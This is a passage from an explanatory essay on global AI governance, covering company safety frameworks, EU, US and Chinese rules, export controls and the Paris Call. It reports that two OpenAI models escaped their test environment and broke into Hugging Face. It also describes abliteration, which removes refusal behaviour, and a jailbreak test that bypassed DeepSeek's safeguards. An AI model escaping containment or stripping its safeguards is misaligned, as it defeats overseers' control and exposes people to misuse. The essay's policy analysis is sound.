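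He thinks a company is less likely to do it. He imagines one that monopolises frontier AI, acquires $1 trillion of machinery and doubles it every month for nine months. The company would then own $512 trillion of machinery, more than the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. He first thought it unlikely that machinery would copy itself that fast soon after AGI, but later judged it more plausible.

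### A second great divergence

In the White House paper of January 2026, the Council of Economic Advisers also predicts that AI could widen the gaps between countries, but for different reasons. The paper's title refers to the Great Divergence, historians' name for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The Council ranks the United States first on most measures of investment, performance and adoption, China second and the European Union third. It notes that the European Union's share of world output has already fallen from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025.

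The Council leaves AGI out of its analysis, so its paper neither supports nor contradicts Davidson's growth equation. Its evidence is mostly about inputs such as money and computing power, in which the United States leads by a wide margin, but the Council acknowledges that Israel and Singapore have the highest use per person of Anthropic's Claude. The advisers were also writing in support of the president's policies, which they credit with securing the American lead.

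In the first divergence, a group of countries pulled ahead of the rest, but the leader within that group changed. Britain pulled ahead first, and the United States overtook it while the gap with poorer countries was still growing. A second divergence could similarly leave both the United States and China far ahead of Africa, with China taking the lead.

Microsoft's figures on AI use give only mixed support for a widening gap. In the first half of 2025, 22.9 per cent of working-age people in rich countries used AI, compared with 13.1 per cent in poorer ones. A year later, the figures were 28.8 and 16.2 per cent. The gap grew from 9.8 to 12.6 percentage points, but the ratio between the two rates barely changed, from about 1.75 to 1.78. The Council itself suggests that poorer countries might reach AI directly through smartphones, as many went straight to mobile phones without building landlines.

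### Export controls

The American government wants to dominate AI partly by exporting American technology, which would speed up the diffusion that Davidson thinks a leader would have to stop. But it also restricts China's access to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, through controls introduced in October 2022 and tightened in 2023 and 2024. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell a fairly advanced chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers.

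China restricts exports too. In August 2020 it began requiring export licences for several AI technologies, including the kind that recommends videos to users, which gave Beijing a say in any sale of TikTok's algorithm. Since 2023 it has also required licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that chip makers use. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, then suspended the ban for a year in November 2025. The metal controls do more to put pressure on a rival's factories than to keep knowledge at home. That pressure could be considerable, because China produces nearly all of the world's new gallium, and data centres alone could need more than 10 per cent of today's supply by 2030.

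Chinese models have stayed no more than a few months behind despite the American controls. The controls may still have kept them from catching up, since nobody knows what Moonshot would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. According to Huxiu, the controls pushed Chinese developers towards efficient models and domestic hardware. If so, they slowed China in the short run but gave it a reason to build the industry that the United States wanted to hold back.

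Britain once banned skilled workers from emigrating, but mechanics left anyway. An AI model's weights are even easier to move, since one download is enough. The factories that make the most advanced chips are much harder to copy, so controls on chips and chip-making machines are more likely to work than controls on models.

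## Who is setting safety standards for AI

Several governments and a handful of companies are writing safety standards for AI, and no set has spread worldwide. An American company that releases a powerful model in late 2026 has to satisfy European law, Californian law and its own safety policy. A Chinese company has to file its public chatbot with the internet regulator in Beijing. The company policies came before most of the laws, and lawmakers borrowed heavily from them.

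### The companies' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Each company lists model abilities that could cause great harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets a threshold for each ability. It tests new models against these thresholds and promises particular safeguards if a model crosses one. Under OpenAI's framework, a model that could help people with only basic training make a known biological threat counts as "High" risk, and the company must guard against that misuse before releasing the model.

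At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Meta and the Chinese company Zhipu, promised to publish safety frameworks. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds.

Each company still chooses its own thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite its policy. OpenAI's 2025 policy lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development, even if its rivals did not, when its safeguards fell behind. Safeguards cost the company money and mostly protect other people, as a double hull does on an oil tanker, so a company that keeps strict rules alone may lose business to one that doesn't.

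In September 2026, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, spoke to the United Nations Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Altman wanted common standards for measuring what models can do, and Amodei wanted ways for countries to verify one another's claims. Both may be sincerely worried, but they would also gain from a rule that stopped rivals from skipping safeguards, which helps explain why their companies ask governments for rules.

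Companies also continue to make voluntary pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*). The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that holds conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles invited the companies to Scotland.

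### Laws built on the frameworks

In September 2025, California made the companies' practice of publishing safety frameworks a legal duty. Its law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state does not approve the thresholds companies set, but it can fine a company that fails to follow its own framework. New York passed a similar law three months later.

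The European Union arrived at similar standards through its AI Act, a 2024 law that requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all makers of general-purpose models, while its safety chapter applies only to the few that make the most advanced ones, who must write a Safety and Security Framework. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that each of these companies must also divide four tasks among its staff: overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and checking that the rest of the system works.

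| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for strict duties | Model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations | More than 10²⁶ calculations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as California |
| Enforcement begins | August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
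| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European fine is in a different class. For Anthropic, at its present rate of sales, it could reach about $2 billion.

The laws copy the form of the company frameworks but add little about how dangerous a model is allowed to be. Europe adds the most, with a code that lists four risks every framework must cover: biological and similar weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. The code also calls for outside evaluators in many cases, and the Commission has held a workshop on how qualified and independent they should be.

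Rabitz's theory that binding rules repeat early voluntary guidelines fits the content of these laws well but their timing badly. Only 22 months passed between Anthropic's policy and the European code, and few countries had the technology. But Rabitz was writing about treaties. A single legislature can act without waiting for others, and California's has most of the leading companies in its state.

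### Europe's market and Europe's delays

The AI Act covers far more than the largest models. According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, the law bans nine practices, including social scoring and the use of AI to read emotions at work or in schools. The ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, applies from December 2026. "High-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applications or score borrowers, must meet requirements on data, accuracy and human oversight.

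A 2026 amendment postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for most uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices. The main reason was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, and without one it has to work out for itself what the law requires.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for AI standards in May 2023. The bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then a new one in August 2025. The first standard, on how AI companies should manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the request. The Commission has not yet asked for any standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to the code of practice instead, but following the code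 does not give them the same presumption of compliance as following a standard would.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU's high-risk AI rules were too demanding from the start and that Brussels has only bought itself time. National governments are behind too. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March only eight member states had told the Commission their contact point for enforcement, a step due the previous August.

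Since 2 August 2026, as scheduled, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale and fine their makers (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). According to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). But the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026).

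An incident in July had already shown how much the office depends on what companies disclose. Two OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there were and what they changed afterwards. Three civil society groups argue in an open letter that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, which the EU can't check (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

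Bradford's account depends on companies finding it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere. Early evidence seems to support this. Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the EU code of practice, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic signed too, although the American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi (2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). In July 2026, OpenAI publicly explained how its safety work matched the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*).

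Compliance costs also help Europe set the standard for safety testing. A car maker pays for a part that meets a stricter standard on every car, but an AI company tests a model for dangerous abilities once, however many people use it, so it would save little by skipping the test for American customers. The high-risk rules lack this advantage, because a firm can sell the same recruiting software in Texas without the European paperwork.

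Signing the code is weak evidence that Europe changed what companies do, however, since the signatories were already testing models and publishing frameworks. It would be stronger evidence if a company delayed or altered a model worldwide because the AI Office objected. Companies can also withhold models from the EU, as Meta did in 2024 with its open models that could interpret images. Meta has refused to sign the code, though it still has to obey the Act.

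Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung forecast in 2022 that the European rules would influence other countries, and thought that large American companies were especially likely to apply the high-risk rules outside Europe. Nobody can test that part of the forecast before December 2027. South Korea and Vietnam are among the governments that have already borrowed the idea of sorting AI by risk, in laws that took effect in early 2026. But South Korea set its threshold for the most powerful models at 10²⁶ calculations, the same as California's and ten times the European figure.

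### Washington tests but does not require

The American federal government has moved away from binding safety rules. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That June his administration renamed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

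The Center also tests Chinese models, which anyone can download. In September 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The results may well be right, but the Center belongs to a government that wants other countries to buy American AI, so they would be more credible abroad if institutes in several countries confirmed them.

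In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board. The bill would allow fines of up to $250,000 a day for each violation, or about $91 million over a year. That would be far more than California can impose but far less than the European maximum for the largest companies.

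Washington's position abroad is clearer. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the Security Council in September that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Krasner would expect this from the country that needs an agreement least, and Rabitz from one that holds most of the technology.

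Whether the technological leader sets the rules depends on whether "leader" means the American government or American companies. The government has written almost nothing that other countries must follow, but the companies supplied the template for both the Californian law and the safety chapter of the European code.

### What China requires at home

China's rules are binding and cover different dangers. Since August 2023, any company offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion has had to pass a security assessment and file the model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Hundreds of services have done so.

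A Chinese national standard sets out the safety tests that a chatbot must pass. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and the first group of risks is political content, such as inciting people to overthrow the state. At least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions on a list it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of the questions on a list it should answer. The tests mostly cover what a chatbot tells the public, whereas the American frameworks cover whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

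China's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework in 2024 and revised it in 2025. The framework discusses the misuse of AI for weapons and the loss of human control, but companies do not have to follow it. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed voluntary domestic safety commitments.

China moved first on labelling. In March 2025 its regulators published rules requiring a visible mark on AI-generated text, images, sound and video and a hidden mark in the file, along with a compulsory technical standard. The rules and the standard took effect less than six months later, while Europe's labelling duties began to apply only in August 2026. The comparison counts against Büthe and Mattli's explanation if it is taken to favour Europe, whose standards bodies needed 41 months to produce one document. It fits their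 general point better, because China's regulators and standards committee work as a single system and can move quickly.

China's standard came early but did not become the global one. More than 180 organisations have signed a European code on labelling AI content. OpenAI, one of the signatories, marks its output with Content Credentials, a specification from an industry coalition, and with Google's SynthID watermark. The duty to label comes from European law, but mostly American engineers developed the methods.

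China's plan for influence abroad relies on institutions and free models. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai, and stressed help for developing countries. At the Security Council in 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against forcing countries to take sides and urged them to promote open-source models. Poorer governments have good reasons to like this offer, but accepting it would mean taking Chinese technology and a seat in a new organisation, not adopting China's filing rules.

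### Committees and testing institutes

The main international body for AI standards is a joint committee of ISO and the IEC, set up in 2017. The American national standards body runs its secretariat, its first chair worked for the Chinese company Huawei, and it first met in Beijing. The committee's best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, appeared in December 2023. An organisation that adopts it must write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks its systems pose to people, and audit itself. An outside auditor can then certify its compliance.

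The standard sets no limit on what a model may do, so a company could be certified and still release a dangerous model, provided it had managed the risk through the required steps. The Commission asked European bodies to write their own standards partly because it did not think the international ones protected people's health and rights well enough for the AI Act. Büthe and Mattli would have expected Europe to get the standards it wanted through ISO, but here it chose to write separate ones.

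Government testing institutes may have more say over what safety means in practice. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and the EU, formed a network of these institutes in November 2024. A year later it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain coordinates it, and developers and researchers in other countries use Inspect, the British institute's free software for testing models. Britain once played a similar part in the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). China is not a member of the network, which can't make companies hand over their models.

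### Paris and Bridgetown

On 9 November 2026 President Macron of France gathered about fifty political leaders, company heads and researchers, most of them by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the text. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, a public store of test results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down models within their control, even during training.

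The declaration's wording gives developers wide discretion. They will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with their existing arrangements. They will also comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds nothing in countries without such standards. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacks teeth.

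The list of signatories has since changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six countries and ten companies and notes that others may still join. The Dutch government's copy also lists Japan, Britain and Sierra Leone. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part.

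| Company | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | European code, by January 2026 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Safety chapter only | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No |

The third column's entries for xAI and the Chinese companies come from *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, and may be out of date.

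In 1906 Britain signed the wireless treaty over Marconi's objections. In 2026 the positions were reversed, as leading American companies signed a declaration on AI and their government did not. Drezner's theory predicts that such a declaration will achieve little, because the governments of two of the three largest markets did not sign. Both had signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit in 2023, but it imposed no obligations.

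Two weeks after Paris, at the end of a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that AI makers should be accountable for their products, as the makers of aircraft and medicines are (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

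Many governments at Bridgetown also wanted the means to build and use AI themselves. The host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants asked for shared pools of computing power. Countries without frontier models give up little by accepting strict rules on them, so the bargaining may depend on what the countries with the models offer in return.

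Incident reporting is the most likely subject for early agreement. Altman, Guterres, the Paris signatories and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio have all asked for it, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building AI. After Chernobyl, states also agreed to warn each other of accidents before they agreed on how to prevent them.

### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model keeps some of its maker's norms wherever it runs. Chinese models often refuse questions about the Tiananmen Square killings or repeat the official position, even when run on a computer in Brazil. But the person who runs the model can change this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China.

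Users can also weaken a model's safeguards. In a technique called abliteration, a user finds the pattern of internal activity that accompanies a refusal and removes it, which makes the model refuse far less often. This takes little computing power and no retraining, and users have done it to both American and Chinese models.

European law does not handle this case well. The Commission's guidelines treat someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Abliteration uses a tiny fraction of that, so a person who uses it to strip out a model's safeguards does not take on the provider's duties. The original maker has met its duties if the version it released was safe enough. The Paris Call names abliteration as a risk, but asks developers only to acknowledge that risk while preserving the benefits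 of open models.

Releasing a model openly is a weak way to spread its maker's norms. Most users never change a model, so its defaults on politics or manners may spread widely. But the rules that matter most for safety are the ones a determined misuser would remove, and these hold only if the maker left the dangerous ability out of the model or the companies that host it enforce them.

### Five forecasts

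American officials expect other countries to adopt American practice along with American technology. The US government's 2025 AI plan proposed exporting complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. Allies that depend on these packages would have little reason to write rules their suppliers dislike. But American companies signed the European code over their government's objections, so countries that buy American technology can still regulate American firms.

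The case for China rests on its low prices and its attention to poorer countries. If governments in Africa and Southeast Asia build their services on free Chinese models, they may also train their officials in China and join its proposed organisation. Some may adopt Chinese technical standards because the products they use already meet them. So far, other countries have adopted China's models much more widely than its rules.

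Uuk reports that the EU is renewing its push for a global pact because the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, sees a chance to discuss the subject with Congress but expects it to take time. Europe can act without a pact, since the AI Office can already restrict sales in a market that companies don't want to lose, but this depends on 36 people, or many more, being able to judge whether a company's claims are true.

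People who expect companies to set the standards can point to the laws, in which lawmakers copied the companies' own practices. They did so because nobody else knew how to test for dangerous abilities, and because the models change faster than committees can write standards. Corporate standards are weak on enforcement. Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that the companies themselves say prevention "cannot be left to them".

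Drezner's argument leads to the last forecast, that there will be no common standards while the United States, China and Europe want different things. Of the forecasts, this one fits the present record best, but it applies only to the hardest questions. The same governments could agree on how to classify an incident or run a test while disagreeing about which models to ban, much as they use the same unit of electrical resistance but different plugs.

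| Who sets the standards | What would show the forecast wrong | When to look |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Allies that buy American systems adopt strict rules that Washington opposes, and American companies comply | After the new Congress meets in January 2027 |
| China | Countries that rely on Chinese models ignore China's standards and its new organisation | Once the organisation publishes its first rules |
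| European Union | Companies sell separate European versions, or Brussels postpones the high-risk rules again | December 2027 |
| Companies | A government sets a limit that companies had not chosen, and they follow it everywhere | After the first European or American order to withdraw a model |
| Nobody | The United States and China accept the same binding rule on testing or incidents | Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, and the UN's deadline that November |

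Britain has said it will use its year leading the G20 to seek a single set of global standards, and Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither country makes the leading models or has one of the largest markets, so if either succeeds, engineers' committees and good organisation will have mattered more than power. A serious accident could also change governments' positions. Within about two months of the break-in at Hugging Face, Brussels had asked questions and the Security Council had met, but no binding international rule had followed.
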